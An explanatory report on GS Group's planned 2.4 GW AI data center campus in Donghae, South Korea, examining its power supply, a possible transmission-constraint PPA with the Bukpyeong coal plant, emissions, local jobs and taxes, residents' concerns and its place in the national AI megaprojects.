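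Nearby plants also don't guarantee that the campus can get their power. The campus needs its own substations and local lines, which were still a central problem for the project in September, according to 이 (2026), in *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까*. A substation that can serve a 100 MW building may be far too small for 1.2 GW.

A load this large could also destabilize the grid if it disconnected suddenly. The east coast lines are limited partly because the grid must stay stable if one of them fails. Data centers often switch to their batteries when the voltage dips. In July 2024, a line fault in Virginia caused data centers there to drop about 1,500 MW of demand almost at once. If the Donghae campus did the same after a fault, the coast would have over a gigawatt of extra power just as it lost a line. The grid operator could count on the campus to provide its full relief to the lines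 only if GS's equipment can stay connected through such faults.

The surplus is also temporary. The government plans to stop all 60 of the country's coal units by 2040, 21 of them before the end of their design lives, according to 황 (2026), in *[이슈]석탄발전 60기, 2040년까지 멈출 수 있나*. The east coast's eight large units are among the newest, so they are probably among those 21. The government may preserve up to 10 units nationwide, but iNews24 describes them as a reserve for energy security, which would make them poorly suited to supplying a data center around the clock. Without coal, the coast's large plants would all be nuclear. Two more reactors under construction in Uljin, due in about 2032 and 2033, would bring nuclear capacity there to about 11.5 GW. The old lines could carry almost all of that, and a single new link would carry the rest.

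## Where will the electricity come from?

GS has not named a source of electricity for the campus. The first 100 MW block has a power permit, but no report describes a supply contract for the other 2.3 GW. KEPCO is the most likely supplier. Whichever company supplies the campus, coal plants on the coast would generate most of the extra electricity it uses as long as the transmission lines to Seoul stay full.

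### What GS has secured so far

Voltgrid News compared several reports of the groundbreaking, and none identified the power source, how the utility would supply the power, or what new transmission equipment the 2028 and 2029 targets would require. The first block's permit suggests that officials think the grid can serve it. A supply contract would be stronger evidence, because it would commit KEPCO to a capacity and a date, and the customer to paying. GS may have signed one without announcing it, but if so, it would have an obvious reason to tell lenders and tenants.

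이 reported in early September that Gangwon Province has proposed supplying the campus in stages through two substations, Donghae and Bukpyeong. On September 9, Governor Woo Sang-ho and KEPCO's president, Kim Dong-cheol, signed a memorandum on power for AI data centers in the province. According to *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026), the two sides will cooperate on the national backbone grid, permits, talks with other agencies and public acceptance, and will set up a working-level body.

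GS did not sign the memorandum, and Kim's account of it does not give a capacity, completion date or division of costs. Woo promised to help KEPCO expand the infrastructure "on schedule", but the article does not give a schedule. The memorandum still has some value to GS because KEPCO runs the grid and its president has now publicly backed data centers in Gangwon.

KEPCO cannot always supply what developers ask for. By August 2023, 117 data centers had applied for a combined 7,343 MW to be supplied by 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Electricity Consumption Increased Sixfold in 4 Years*. KEPCO estimated that it could serve only 76 of them, with 4,718 MW. Phase one of Donghae would equal a quarter of that amount.

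### What the substations would have to deliver

A substation uses transformers to change the voltage between the long-distance lines and the lines that serve customers. For a given current, a higher voltage carries more power. In a three-phase line, the kind that grids use, the maximum is roughly

power = √3 × voltage × current.

A circuit running at 1,200 amps, for example, carries about 320 MW at 154 kilovolts (kV) and about 720 MW at 345 kV. KEPCO normally connects customers of 10 to 400 MW at 154 kV and larger ones at 345 kV. Engineers also add a spare circuit so that the customer keeps its supply if another fails.

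The table applies these rules to each stage of the campus. The third column assumes that GS's figures refer to IT load and that the site only just meets the draft decree's limit of 1.5.

| Stage | Grid power if GS's figure covers the whole site | Grid power if it is IT load | Usual voltage | Circuits, including one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 100 MW | 150 MW | 154 kV | 2 |
| Whole main site | 700 MW | 1,050 MW | 345 kV | 2–3 |
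| Phase one | 1,200 MW | 1,800 MW | 345 kV | 3–4 |
| Both phases | 2,400 MW | 3,600 MW | 345 kV | 5–7 |

The first block therefore needs an ordinary industrial connection, which an existing substation could plausibly provide. The rest of phase one needs a different class of equipment. GS might avoid some of that equipment by connecting the main site's three zones separately, since each would average about 230 MW, but upstream substations would still have to carry the full load.

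Some reports also describe an underground line from the Bukpyeong substation. Burying a line avoids pylons, but it costs several times as much as an overhead line, and a damaged cable can take weeks to repair. The line could also supply the campus only if the substation's transformers and the lines feeding it have enough capacity.

KEPCO has about three years, until the end of 2029, to supply power to phase one. High-voltage substations in South Korea often take longer than that from planning to operation, so the missing dates matter. A published order for 345 kV transformers, or work starting on a new substation, would be stronger evidence that the 2029 target can be met than another memorandum.

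### How a transmission-constraint PPA would work

The headline of 이's article raises the possibility of solving the campus's power problem with a "transmission-constraint PPA", a direct contract between a power plant that cannot sell all its electricity because transmission lines are full and a new customer nearby. South Korea's ordinary PPAs cover only renewables, but the Electric Utility Act has also allowed transmission-constraint PPAs since August 7, 2024, as Shin & Kim explained in a briefing that September.

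A draft rule from the energy ministry, written in 2024 to put the change into practice, sets out most of the procedure:

1. The supplier registers with the Korea Power Exchange. The plant must be in an area where a transmission constraint prevents the best use of its equipment.
2. The supplier finds a customer next to the plant. The customer's facility must be new.
3. The plant supplies the customer, and meters that meet the wholesale market's standards record how much.
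4. The supplier, the power exchange and KEPCO share hourly figures for the plant's output and the customer's use.

The draft also forbids arrangements that give one party an excessive gain or loss, or put an unfair burden on other electricity users. It leaves everything else to a later notice from the minister.

The draft rule limits buyers to new facilities near the power plant. This prevents existing factories from using it to leave KEPCO and keeps the electricity off the congested lines. The Donghae campus fits both conditions well, since it would be new and GS Group owns a constrained plant in the same city. The draft does not restrict the fuel, so a coal plant could qualify.

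It is less clear how much electricity such a contract could cover. Shin & Kim described the law as letting generators sell the electricity that the constraint had kept out of the wholesale market. On that reading, the campus could buy from the plant only when the lines were full. Because a data center runs day and night, the campus would need a KEPCO contract for the rest of the time. The draft rule refers more broadly to electricity from a plant in a constrained area, which could include all of the plant's output.

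The constraint may also end early in the contract. If the new link to Seoul opens in 2029 or 2030, the coal plant may be able to sell most of its output to the market just as phase one is due to open. The draft has no provision for what happens to the contract if the original reason for it is gone. Lenders to such projects usually want the power supply settled for at least as long as the loan.

Shin & Kim warned in 2024 that the detailed rules were still missing. A lack of detailed rules had also stalled a separate scheme, the special energy zones. In early 2026, an industry official told Bizhankook that developers who asked about power purchase agreements in Gangwon or South Jeolla were told that such agreements were impossible.

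### Who would pay for the grid and the backup?

A campus with a direct contract would still need KEPCO, because the plant will sometimes stop and, even when it runs, the grid keeps the voltage and frequency steady. The draft rule doesn't specify what the customer should pay for these services. Officials might take an approach similar to a 2024 draft for the special zones, which Shin & Kim also summarized. Under that draft, buyers would sign a supply contract with KEPCO alongside the direct one.

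Park Jong-bae, the Konkuk University professor who favors building outside the capital region, wants regional AI data centers to contract directly with nearby plants and pay drastically lower transmission fees, according to Asia Business Daily. Lower fees make sense for electricity that travels only a few kilometers, but much less sense for backup. If KEPCO has to keep 1.2 GW available in case the plant fails, it needs nearly the same substations as if it supplied the campus all year. A fair tariff would therefore charge little for transmitting the plant's electricity and full price for reserved capacity.

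The new-customer condition partly addresses the "cherry-picking" objection to wider PPAs, because KEPCO would not lose any existing revenue. But if the campus would otherwise have bought from KEPCO, other customers still lose the contribution it would have made to fixed costs. They would be worse off only if that contribution exceeded the extra cost of serving the campus.

### What it would do to the price

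When the transmission lines are full, the coal plant often has no other buyer for the power it could sell to the campus. It gains from any price above the cost of its fuel, carbon permits and other running expenses. The campus saves money as long as the price plus grid and backup charges is below KEPCO's tariff. The contract price would fall between those limits.

Since GS would be both buyer and seller, the electricity price would also determine which GS company makes the profit. A lower price would shift profit from the coal plant to GS AI Infra, benefiting the outside shareholders who may own nearly half of that company. Those shareholders and the lenders would have good reason to insist on a pricing formula that GS could not easily change.

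No estimate for this kind of contract has appeared, but there is one for a related scheme in which large companies buy directly from the wholesale market. Hyeonjeong Park (2025), writing for the energy company Enel X Korea, put the saving at about 30 won per kilowatt-hour after grid fees. She compared it with an average industrial tariff of 185.5 won at the end of 2024. (Enel X sells energy services, so it benefits if companies find direct purchases attractive.)

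Against the general rate of 172.99 won that data centers pay, the saving shrinks:

172.99 − (185.5 − 30) ≈ 17.5 won per kWh.

For phase one at 80% load, that comes to about 147 billion won a year. Backup could absorb most of it. At an assumed charge of 8,000 won per kilowatt a month, reserving 1.2 GW would cost

1.2 million kW × 8,000 won × 12 ≈ 115 billion won a year.

Some of this may already be in Park's grid fees, so the two figures could overlap. A constrained plant might also sell for less than the wholesale price, which would make the saving larger. But a direct contract could easily be only slightly cheaper than buying from KEPCO, and its main attraction would then be something else, such as a fixed price over many years.

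### Can the Bukpyeong coal plant supply the campus?

GS Donghae Electric Power owns the 1.19 GW Bukpyeong coal plant, which has two units of about 595 MW each. The data center directory Baxtel says, without citing a source, that the campus will draw power directly from the plant, making money from capacity that the constraint leaves idle. Another directory, Data Center Map, says only that GS will use its existing power infrastructure near the site, in an entry titled *GS Donghae AI Data Center*.

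Neither GS nor the government has confirmed either version. GS came closest when it said it chose the east coast for its power generation base, according to Voltgrid News, which cites Digital Today. That could refer to the coal plant, the reactors in Uljin or the whole coast.

The idea makes commercial sense because a large customer in the same city would let the Bukpyeong plant run more often. The plant has had to halt operations because there was no way to transmit its electricity, according to Asia Business Daily's *Donghaean-Metropolitan Transmission Line "Terminus"* from March 2025. But the plant alone cannot supply a 1.2 GW site without interruption.

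A coal plant uses some of its own electricity for pumps, fans and pollution controls. If these take 5% of its output, the Bukpyeong plant can deliver about 1.13 GW, slightly less than phase one needs at full load. The shortfall would be much larger if GS's 1.2 GW figure covers only IT load, which excludes cooling.

Outages are a bigger problem than the plant's size. If each unit is available 85% of the time and the units stop independently, both would be running 72% of the time, only one 26% of the time, and neither about 2% of the time, or eight days a year. A widely used industry standard for reliable data centers corresponds to less than two hours of downtime a year. GS could schedule maintenance so that the units rarely stop together, but a fault in shared equipment could still shut down both.

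Over a whole year, the plant and phase one match remarkably well:

- The plant could deliver 1.13 GW × 85% × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.4 TWh.
- Phase one at 80% would use 1.2 GW × 80% × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.4 TWh.

Supply does not match demand in every hour. At 80% load the campus needs 960 MW, but when one unit is down for a three-week overhaul, the other delivers only about 565 MW. This leaves the campus short by nearly 400 MW for the entire overhaul. Diesel generators would have to burn about 2.4 million liters a day to fill that gap, which is why operators keep them for emergencies.

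The plant is also too big for the first block. Coal units can't run steadily at very low output. If the minimum is around half of capacity, one unit has to produce about 300 MW, three times what the block could use. The other 200 MW would have to go out over the congested lines. A contract with the plant would therefore make more sense once the campus was using several hundred megawatts.

Even if GS contracts to buy electricity from its own plant, it will need a grid connection for the full load of the campus. A direct contract can change who sells the electricity and at what price, but it does very little to reduce KEPCO's work on the substations.

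### How much electricity the campus would use

At full load all year, phase one would use 10.5 TWh and the whole campus 21 TWh. In its 11th Basic Plan for electricity, finalized in early 2025, the government projected that all South Korean data centers together would use 8.2 TWh in 2025 and 30 TWh in 2038, according to Asia Business Daily. At a more realistic 80% load, phase one would use slightly more than the 2025 projection, and both phases together would use more than half of the 2038 projection.

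Those projections are already out of date. The plan put data centers' peak demand at 6.2 GW in 2038, but the government now wants 18.4 GW of capacity by 2035, according to a Jaekyung Ilbo report cited by Voltgrid News. This target is consistent with the headline of 손 (2026), *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?*, which refers to a ninefold expansion by 2035. 손 puts the 2024 capacity of the country's 325 or more data centers at just over 2 GW.

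The new target has no official electricity forecast, but the old plan's figures allow a rough estimate. Using 30 TWh a year with a peak of 6.2 GW means an average load of about 55% of peak. At that rate, 18.4 GW would use about 89 TWh a year. At 80%, it would use 129 TWh, nearly a quarter of what KEPCO sold in 2025. These estimates assume that developers build everything and find customers for it.

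If Donghae's tenants were slow to arrive, its own average load could stay well below 55% for several years.

### Emissions from coal and from the average grid

Burning bituminous coal releases about 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of heat, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) default factor. A plant that turns 40% of the heat into electricity needs 9 gigajoules of heat and emits about 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour. South Korea's whole grid has recently averaged around 0.42 tonnes, because nuclear plants and renewables supply much of the electricity.

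| Load | Electricity per year | CO₂ if all from coal | CO₂ at the grid average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block at 80% | 0.7 TWh | 0.6 million tonnes | 0.3 million tonnes |
| Phase one at 60% | 6.3 TWh | 5.4 million tonnes | 2.6 million tonnes |
| Phase one at 80% | 8.4 TWh | 7.1 million tonnes | 3.5 million tonnes |
| Phase one at full load | 10.5 TWh | 8.9 million tonnes | 4.4 million tonnes |
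| Both phases at 80% | 16.8 TWh | 14.3 million tonnes | 7.1 million tonnes |
| Both phases at full load | 21.0 TWh | 17.9 million tonnes | 8.8 million tonnes |

South Korea emits roughly 690 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so running phase one on coal at 80% load would add about 1%. If GS's capacity figures refer to IT load, all these estimates could rise by up to half.

Companies that buy from KEPCO usually estimate their emissions from the grid average, but that figure probably understates the Donghae campus's effect in the first years. When the lines to Seoul are full, only the coast's coal plants have output to spare, so if the campus draws another 100 MW, a coal plant generates it, whether GS buys from the plant or from KEPCO.

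Once a new link opens, the same coal plant could send its electricity to Seoul, where it would often replace gas. If the campus used that electricity instead, gas plants near the capital would have to generate more. According to Asia Business Daily, gas-fired heat and power plants emit half as much carbon as coal plants, so the campus's effect on emissions would fall to roughly the grid average. The link's opening date could therefore affect emissions more than the wording of GS's contract.

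The contract would greatly affect how tenants account for their electricity, though. A tenant that bought KEPCO's ordinary supply could report roughly the average mix, while one that bought through a coal PPA would report coal power, even if the same plant produced the electricity in both cases.

### Coal's end date and the customers' targets

The government plans to end all coal power by 2040. If phase one opens in 2029, the Bukpyeong plant could supply it for about 11 years, but the buildings could last for decades. The plant opened in 2017 and would normally run into the 2040s, so its owner would already have reason to seek compensation for closing early. A long contract with the campus would strengthen that claim and give a data center operator an interest in keeping the plant open.

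GS could shorten the contract or include a switch to another power source. Government policy includes converting aging coal plants to gas, heat and power, or hydrogen, according to Chang and colleagues. Bukpyeong is still a fairly new plant, but the 2040 deadline could lead to its conversion too.

Coal would also make the campus harder to sell to some of the customers GS most wants. Google aims to use carbon-free electricity around the clock, and many other large companies have promised to use only renewables. A South Korean tenant without such a target might accept coal for a lower price. GS could supply clean electricity to one tenant and ordinary electricity to another, but it would still need a source of clean electricity.

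Electricity is already scarce. A business association estimated that by 2042 steel, petrochemicals, semiconductors and data centers would be 21.4 TWh short of the carbon-free electricity they need, according to Financial News' *Korea's Four Major Industries Face 'Carbon-Free Power' Shortage* (2025). The association used the estimate to argue for nuclear power purchase agreements, and published it almost a year before the megaprojects, which can only have made the shortage worse.

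GS and the officials have so far answered questions about the amount of power, but not about its carbon emissions. GS points to the coast's existing power plants, and Woo promises permits and talks with residents. At the signing in September, KEPCO said it wanted to apply the principle of generating and consuming electricity locally. Supporters of small-scale renewables often use the same phrase, but the electricity generated on this coast comes mostly from nuclear and coal.

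### The alternatives

**Nuclear.** The reactors down the coast in Uljin would be the obvious source of steady, low-carbon electricity. The nuclear PPA bill from Koh Dong-jin, whom 신 identifies as a former chief executive of Samsung Electronics, would open them to direct contracts, but it needs support from Lee's party. Even if it passes, a contract with an existing reactor would mostly change who can claim its output, because the reactor would generate the same amount as before. Other customers would get a dirtier mix. New reactors would add supply, but the two new ones in Uljin are not due until the early 2030s, and small modular reactors are unlikely to be on the market before the mid-2030s.

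A gas plant would emit roughly half as much as a coal plant and could run at night. The AI data center act does not provide for direct contracts with gas plants, so GS would need another legal route, perhaps a special energy zone. A new gas plant would also take years to build, and whenever it produced more power than the campus used, the surplus would need space on the same full transmission lines. Gas is easier to justify near Seoul, where it wouldn't need long transmission lines, but developers can hardly get data center permits there.

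GS already has a wind power business. GS Wind Power will supply Naver with about 180 GWh a year for 25 years, starting in 2028, from a wind farm in Yeongyang, North Gyeongsang Province, according to Asia Business Daily's *GS Wind Power Signs Onshore Wind PPA Supply Agreement with Naver*. GS called the deal the country's largest onshore wind power purchase agreement. At 80% load, the first block of the Donghae campus would need four contracts of that size to match its yearly electricity use, and phase one would need 47.

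Offshore wind farms are bigger. About 2.4 GW of turbines, running at an average of 40% of capacity, would generate as much electricity in a year as phase one uses, but phase one would still need the grid in calm weeks. The sea off Donghae deepens quickly, so many turbines would have to float, which costs more. New wind farms also face the same transmission problem as the coal plants. In 2024 KEPCO designated 25 east coast substations as full, and Shin & Kim expected new generators to have to wait until July 2026 to connect there, depending on when KEPCO finished extra lines.

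Price is another obstacle. Asia Business Daily reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, put the lifetime cost of South Korean onshore wind at $120 per megawatt-hour in late 2023. That is 160 to 180 won per kilowatt-hour at the exchange rates of the past half year. Data centers pay KEPCO about the same, but KEPCO's price also covers the grid and backup power.

Batteries could keep the computers running through a voltage dip, or let the campus draw less from the grid for a few hours on a cold evening. Supplying phase one at full load for four hours would take 4.8 GWh of batteries. Covering the shortfall during a three-week overhaul of one coal unit would take about 200 GWh, so the campus needs the grid for that.

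## What will the campus bring to Donghae, and what worries residents?

GS estimates that phase one will need a cumulative total of about 70,000 workers during construction, but only about 1,000 once it is running. Donghae could also gain tax revenue, orders for local firms and training for young people. No published terms require GS to deliver a set amount of any of these. At a meeting eight days before the groundbreaking, residents asked for firmer plans for local hiring and for environmental checks that cover the whole project.

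In July, Donghae's mayor, Lee Jeong-hak, told reporters that a new company is not a success unless it brings more good jobs for citizens. He said the city's population was shrinking, young people were moving away and shops were struggling. At that point the number of jobs, the campus's customers and how GS would run it were all unsettled, as 함 reports.

### How many jobs?

A cumulative count adds up workers over the whole construction period, so it is much larger than the number on site on any one day. 장 does not say what unit GS used. Phase one construction should last about 37 months, from December 2026 to the end of 2029.

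| What the 70,000 may count | Average number on site |
|---|---|
| Days worked | About 80 |
| Months worked | About 1,900 |
| Different people, each staying three months | About 5,700 |
| Years worked | About 22,700 |

Eighty people could not build 15 trillion won of facilities in three years, and 22,700 would equal more than a fifth of the city's population. The actual number is probably between the two middle rows, which would still bring many customers to Donghae's restaurants and guesthouses. If 1,900 workers each spent a million won a month in the city, local businesses would take in about 23 billion won a year until the work ended.

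The figure of 1,000 for the operating stage includes direct and indirect jobs. Indirect workers are employees of contractors and suppliers, and some may not work at the campus or live in Donghae. The province expects between several hundred and about 1,000 jobs, according to 배, so GS's estimate is at the top of that range. In August, Governor Woo Sang-ho gave a looser estimate of 300 to 2,000 people based at the site.

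On GS's figures, the facilities cost

15 trillion won ÷ 1,000 jobs = 15 billion won per lasting job,

or roughly $10 million. With Woo's lowest number it would be 50 billion won. Busan City's *Busan Signs MOU with IGIS Asset Management Co., Ltd* (2025) describes two planned data centers that would cost 1.8 trillion won and create about 300 direct jobs, which works out at 6 billion won each. Donghae looks even worse in this comparison than the numbers suggest, because its 1,000 includes indirect jobs and Busan's 300 does not.

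Busan's job figure is also only a forecast. The best evidence from existing data centers comes from Virginia, which has more of them than any other US state. The state legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building (about 23,000 square meters) employed around 50 people full time, half of them contractors. If GS builds twelve 100 MW buildings and staffs them the same way, phase one would employ 600 people on site. GS's estimate of 1,000 jobs is therefore believable if it includes several hundred indirect jobs.

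The number is small because the buildings take few people to run. Technicians maintain the power and cooling equipment and replace failed parts, guards watch the doors, and customers operate their servers remotely. Still, 1,000 jobs would matter in a city this size. If about half of Donghae's residents work, and residents filled every job, the campus would account for roughly 2% of local employment.

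At a press conference on August 12, Woo responded to doubts about the benefits by saying that filling empty industrial land is already a gain, 함 reports. He has a point, since no other company had taken the site. But the campus could occupy the land for decades, and if jobs are proportional to capacity, the main site will have about 580 jobs on an area the size of 37 soccer fields. A factory might have come later and employed more people.

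### Who would get the work?

The province says GS is to fill a minimum share of some construction jobs with local people. 배 lists security, general services, cleaning, traffic signaling and skilled trades, but gives no percentage. The province also says local residents and specialists are to get priority for jobs in operations and building management once the campus is running.

Most of the jobs on the construction list fall short of what the mayor seems to have meant by good jobs. Skilled trades can pay well, but guards, cleaners and signalers usually earn modest wages, and much of their work will end in 2029. The technical jobs will last longer, but local people have only been promised priority for them. That promise is hard to check, because GS could interview every applicant from Donghae first, hire none of them, and still say it had kept its word.

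Training would make hiring priority more useful to residents. Kangwon National University, Hallym University and Catholic Kwandong University are to run specialized data center courses linked to recruitment. GS staff are to help design the curriculum, teach, mentor students and supervise practical work on site. Kangwon has a campus in Samcheok, just south of Donghae, and Catholic Kwandong is in Gangneung, just north, so students could train without leaving the coast. The first block opens in the second quarter of 2028, which leaves time for a one-year course but not for a new four-year degree.

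GS also expects suppliers and IT service companies to follow it to Donghae. Maintenance contractors have a good reason to come, because they need to be nearby to fix things like broken pumps. Software companies have much less reason, since they can use the campus's computers from Seoul over a fiber line. Woo wants to attract more data centers and AI companies to Chuncheon, Wonju, Gangneung and Samcheok. That could create enough business for suppliers to open offices in Gangwon, but they could choose one of those cities instead of Donghae.

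A project in Busan's Eco Delta City has secured a path to 300 MW of grid power, but its return to the region was only beginning to be measurable in August, according to Breeze in Busan's *Busan Secures 300MW for Eco Delta City. The Economic Test Comes Next* (2026). Donghae is unlikely to have solid numbers on its own return before 2029.

### Local taxes

No forecast of the campus's local taxes has appeared, but South Korea's standard rates give a rough idea. Suppose 5 trillion won of the 15 trillion counts as the taxable value of buildings. The province would collect an acquisition tax of 2.8%, or 140 billion won, once. The city would then collect a yearly property tax of 0.25% on 70% of the value:

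5 trillion won × 70% × 0.25% ≈ 8.8 billion won a year.

South Korea often reduces both taxes for companies that build in industrial complexes, so the actual amounts could be much lower, at least in the first years.

Donghae could host tens of trillions of won in chips and receive no property tax on them, because South Korea's property tax covers land, buildings, ships and aircraft but not servers. Virginia's counties do tax computing equipment, and some get a large share of their revenue that way. Donghae would get a share of GS AI Infra's local income tax, but a company with 12 trillion won of debt may not have much taxable profit for some time.

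GS's coal plant could bring in a little more tax revenue. w.media reports that GS's existing power infrastructure near the site runs at 30% of capacity because of delayed transmission lines. Thermal plants pay a local tax of 0.6 won per kilowatt-hour. If the campus allowed the plant to run at 85%, the extra output would yield about 3.4 billion won a year for the province and the city. It would also increase air pollution for people living nearby.

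### What has GS bound itself to?

GS, the province and the city signed only a memorandum on July 6, Newspim reports. w.media's account of the memorandum covers permits, water and electricity but not hiring. The hiring terms 배 describes come from the province, and none of the coverage mentions a contract, a minimum number of local workers or a penalty for hiring fewer.

On November 19, just before construction began, the city held an interim meeting to identify projects on which it and the data center could cooperate, according to Newspim.

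GS and the city have also set up a joint council, which is discussing how to increase local employment and help the economy. The council is also supposed to encourage construction workers to use Donghae's shops and lodgings. GS and the city plan to keep checking how construction and operation affect the environment and daily life. Nothing published so far shows whether residents have seats on the council, or gives it a budget or the power to compel GS to act, so it should be treated as a place to negotiate rather than a decision-making body.

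Such councils don't always calm people down. Asia Business Daily's *Surging Demand for AIDC* reports that a dispute over an 80 MW data center in Incheon, west of Seoul, led to a public-private council, but there was discord at its first meeting. Opponents took their case to the district mayor on August 18.

Donghae has some leverage over GS, which needs building permits for the other 1.1 GW of phase one and may need the city's help to find land. South Korean law limits how far officials can attach unrelated conditions to a permit, so the city could not simply refuse one until GS hired more local people. It could instead ask GS to sign a separate agreement with numerical targets, and GS would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the city.

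### The meeting on November 20

GS presented its plans to residents at Donghae's lifelong learning center on November 20. It described the construction stages, its measures to reduce noise and electromagnetic fields, and its ideas for using local resources. Residents wanted environmental checks that reflected the full size of the project, and they wanted concrete plans for local hiring, according to Newspim.

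Their first demand is reasonable. Only a 100 MW building has a permit, and a study of that building would miss most of the eventual effects. Noise is a good example. Decibels are logarithmic, so seven identical blocks on the main site, all equally far from a listener, would be louder than one by

10 × log₁₀(7) ≈ 8.5 decibels.

People hear a 10-decibel increase as about a doubling of loudness. A block that was barely acceptable at night could become a nuisance with six more running beside it.

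Two weeks earlier, Democratic Party members of the city council had invited experts to give a public lecture on the project. Newspim reports that the lecture covered the economic effects and two problems that needed checking, low-frequency noise and a heat-island effect from air cooling.

Low-frequency noise is the deep hum of large fans, chillers and generators. It travels farther than high-pitched sound and passes more easily through walls. Ordinary noise measurements can also understate it because they weight each frequency by how well people hear it. At 63 hertz, the usual weighting subtracts about 26 decibels. A site can therefore meet a normal noise limit while its hum keeps people nearby awake. To settle the question, GS would have to publish predicted noise levels at the nearest homes, by frequency, at night and with every block running.

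A heat island is an area that is warmer than its surroundings. With air cooling, nearly all the electricity the campus uses would end up as warm air above the site. At 700 MW, the main site would release about 2,650 watts per square meter, more than twice the strength of the midday summer sun. Wind would carry the heat away. By a simple estimate, a breeze of 3 meters per second, moving through a slice of air 500 meters wide and 100 meters high, absorbs about 180 MW for each degree it warms. The first block would then warm that air by about 0.6°C, and the full main site by almost 4°C. Hot air rises and mixes, so people at ground level would probably feel less than this, and the effect would fade with distance. But the difference between the two estimates is another reason to study the whole campus.

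Woo has played down some of the concerns. He said data centers' difficulties in the United States were about electricity supply, and that South Koreans would bear no burden because KEPCO controls the system. Donghae's households would not face a local price increase, but KEPCO's customers across the country could end up sharing the cost if the campus pays too little for its grid connection. American communities have also objected to noise and water use, which KEPCO does not control. Woo was more convincing when he said the campus posed little risk to tourism because it would occupy a separate space.

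### Electromagnetic fields and the Bukpyeong market

Any wire that carries current produces a magnetic field. South Korea's limit for public exposure to fields from the power grid is 83.3 microtesla. In 2002 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified such fields as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because some studies had found more childhood leukemia in homes where the average field was above 0.3 or 0.4 microtesla. Researchers have not shown that the fields cause the disease.

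The underground line from the Bukpyeong substation to the campus is the part of the project most likely to bring these fields close to people. Its design is not public, but a typical case is easy to work out. Supplying 100 MW at 154 kilovolts takes about 375 amps. If three cables lie side by side, 30 centimeters apart and 1.5 meters deep, the field one meter above the ground is roughly

0.2 × √3 × 375 × 0.3 ÷ 2.5² ≈ 6 microtesla.

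Ten meters to the side, the field falls to about 0.4. Both values are far below the legal limit, but 0.4 is close to the level that worries some parents. The field would be stronger if the line carried more current and weaker if the cables were closer together.

GS changed the route of this line after listening to residents. According to 장, the design now takes it around the area of the Bukpyeong five-day market, a traditional market held on dates ending in 3 and 8. He does not say what the residents objected to. Shoppers spend only a few hours there at a time, so digging up the streets may have bothered traders at least as much as the magnetic field did. The detour is the clearest case so far of residents changing the project. It will also take the line past other properties, where people may also object.

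### Were the permits too fast?

The main permits took three months, a pace President Lee praised. That speed helps Donghae because jobs and tax revenue will start sooner, and because a slow city could lose a project like this to another city.

The usual complaint about fast permits is that residents learn about a project too late to change it, and this complaint is common around Seoul. The Korea Times' *'Why not Gangnam?'* (2026) describes about 20 people protesting every morning outside a district office in the southwest of the city. Residents in the region object to limited public notice, noise, electromagnetic waves, fire risk and the effect on property values. No similar complaint about timing has appeared in coverage of Donghae. 장 lists residents' briefings among the steps GS took between the July agreement and the groundbreaking, and the market detour suggests that GS listened to at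 least some people while designing the line.

The order of events would still support such a complaint. The city granted the building permit in October, the councillors held their lecture on November 6, and GS presented its noise measures on November 20. By then residents had little chance of changing the first building. They have a much better chance of changing the rest of the campus if GS and the city complete the wider environmental checks before the city grants the next building permits.

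## How does the campus fit South Korea's national AI plan?

GS's planned 2.4 GW makes up 29% of the first phase of a national program for AI data centers, and 13% of the 18.4 GW the government wants by 2035. Companies are to pay for nearly all of the program. The government has mostly contributed permits, coordination and a new law, and has so far announced no public money for Donghae.

### The three megaprojects

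On June 29, 2026, Lee presented the megaprojects at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office, with the heads of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him. The projects totaled 1,558 trillion won (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*), or about $1 trillion at the time. That was more than twice the annual state budget of about 728 trillion won (Bae, 2026, *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*).

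The table shows the main plans by region. The data center figures are from Han.

| Region | Chips and robots | AI data centers, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Honam (southwest) | 800 trillion won for four memory plants, two each for Samsung and SK hynix; Hyundai robot factory at Saemangeum | SK, 1 GW |
| Chungcheong (center) | 81 trillion won for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used beside AI processors | Naver, 1 GW; SK, 1 GW |
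| Yeongnam (southeast) | Materials, parts and equipment for chipmaking; humanoid robots | SK, 3 GW |
| Gangwon (northeast) | No large project reported | GS, 2.4 GW |

Gangwon's share of the megaprojects therefore depends almost entirely on GS.

The physical AI program has the most targets and the least clear budget. The government wants South Korea to be the world's top physical AI power by 2030. It plans to train 10,000 robotics specialists over five years and help companies start selling humanoid robots for ten industries in 2028, according to Reuters.

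Edaily lists the largest parts of the whole package, citing a report by Yuanta Securities:

800 (southwestern chip plants) + 81 (HBM) + 550 (data centers) + 30 (chip research) = 1,461 trillion won.

That leaves 97 trillion won of the official total, presumably including physical AI. The first three items are company investments totaling 1,431 trillion won, so at least 91% of the total is private money. The clearest public contribution is the 30 trillion won that the government plans to spend over 15 years on next-generation memory, defense chips and AI chips for devices, according to *韓 대도약 전환점"…서남권 800兆 반도체·AI센터 띄운다(종합)* (여, 손 and 이, 2026). That averages 2 trillion won a year, less than 0.3% of the state budget.

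*AI·반도체에 2500조… ‘대한민국 대도약’ 시동* (박, 2026) reports a larger figure of about 2,500 trillion won, including about 1,000 trillion won for data centers and 1,100 trillion won for chip production. The data center part is larger because it runs to 2035, while the official total counts only the first phase, to 2029.

The 1,558 trillion won total has no single deadline, and just over half of it depends on decisions that SK hynix and Samsung have yet to make. SK hynix plans to spend its 400 trillion won in the southwest in stages, depending on market demand and board approval, according to Reuters. Samsung's chairman called Gwangju, the region's main city, a "candidate" for the company's 400 trillion won.

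Conservative lawmakers objected that companies, not the government, should choose where to build factories. They also doubted that the southwest had enough power, water and skilled workers for chipmaking, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026). This objection applies less to Donghae, since GS already had a power plant there and could hardly have built near Seoul.

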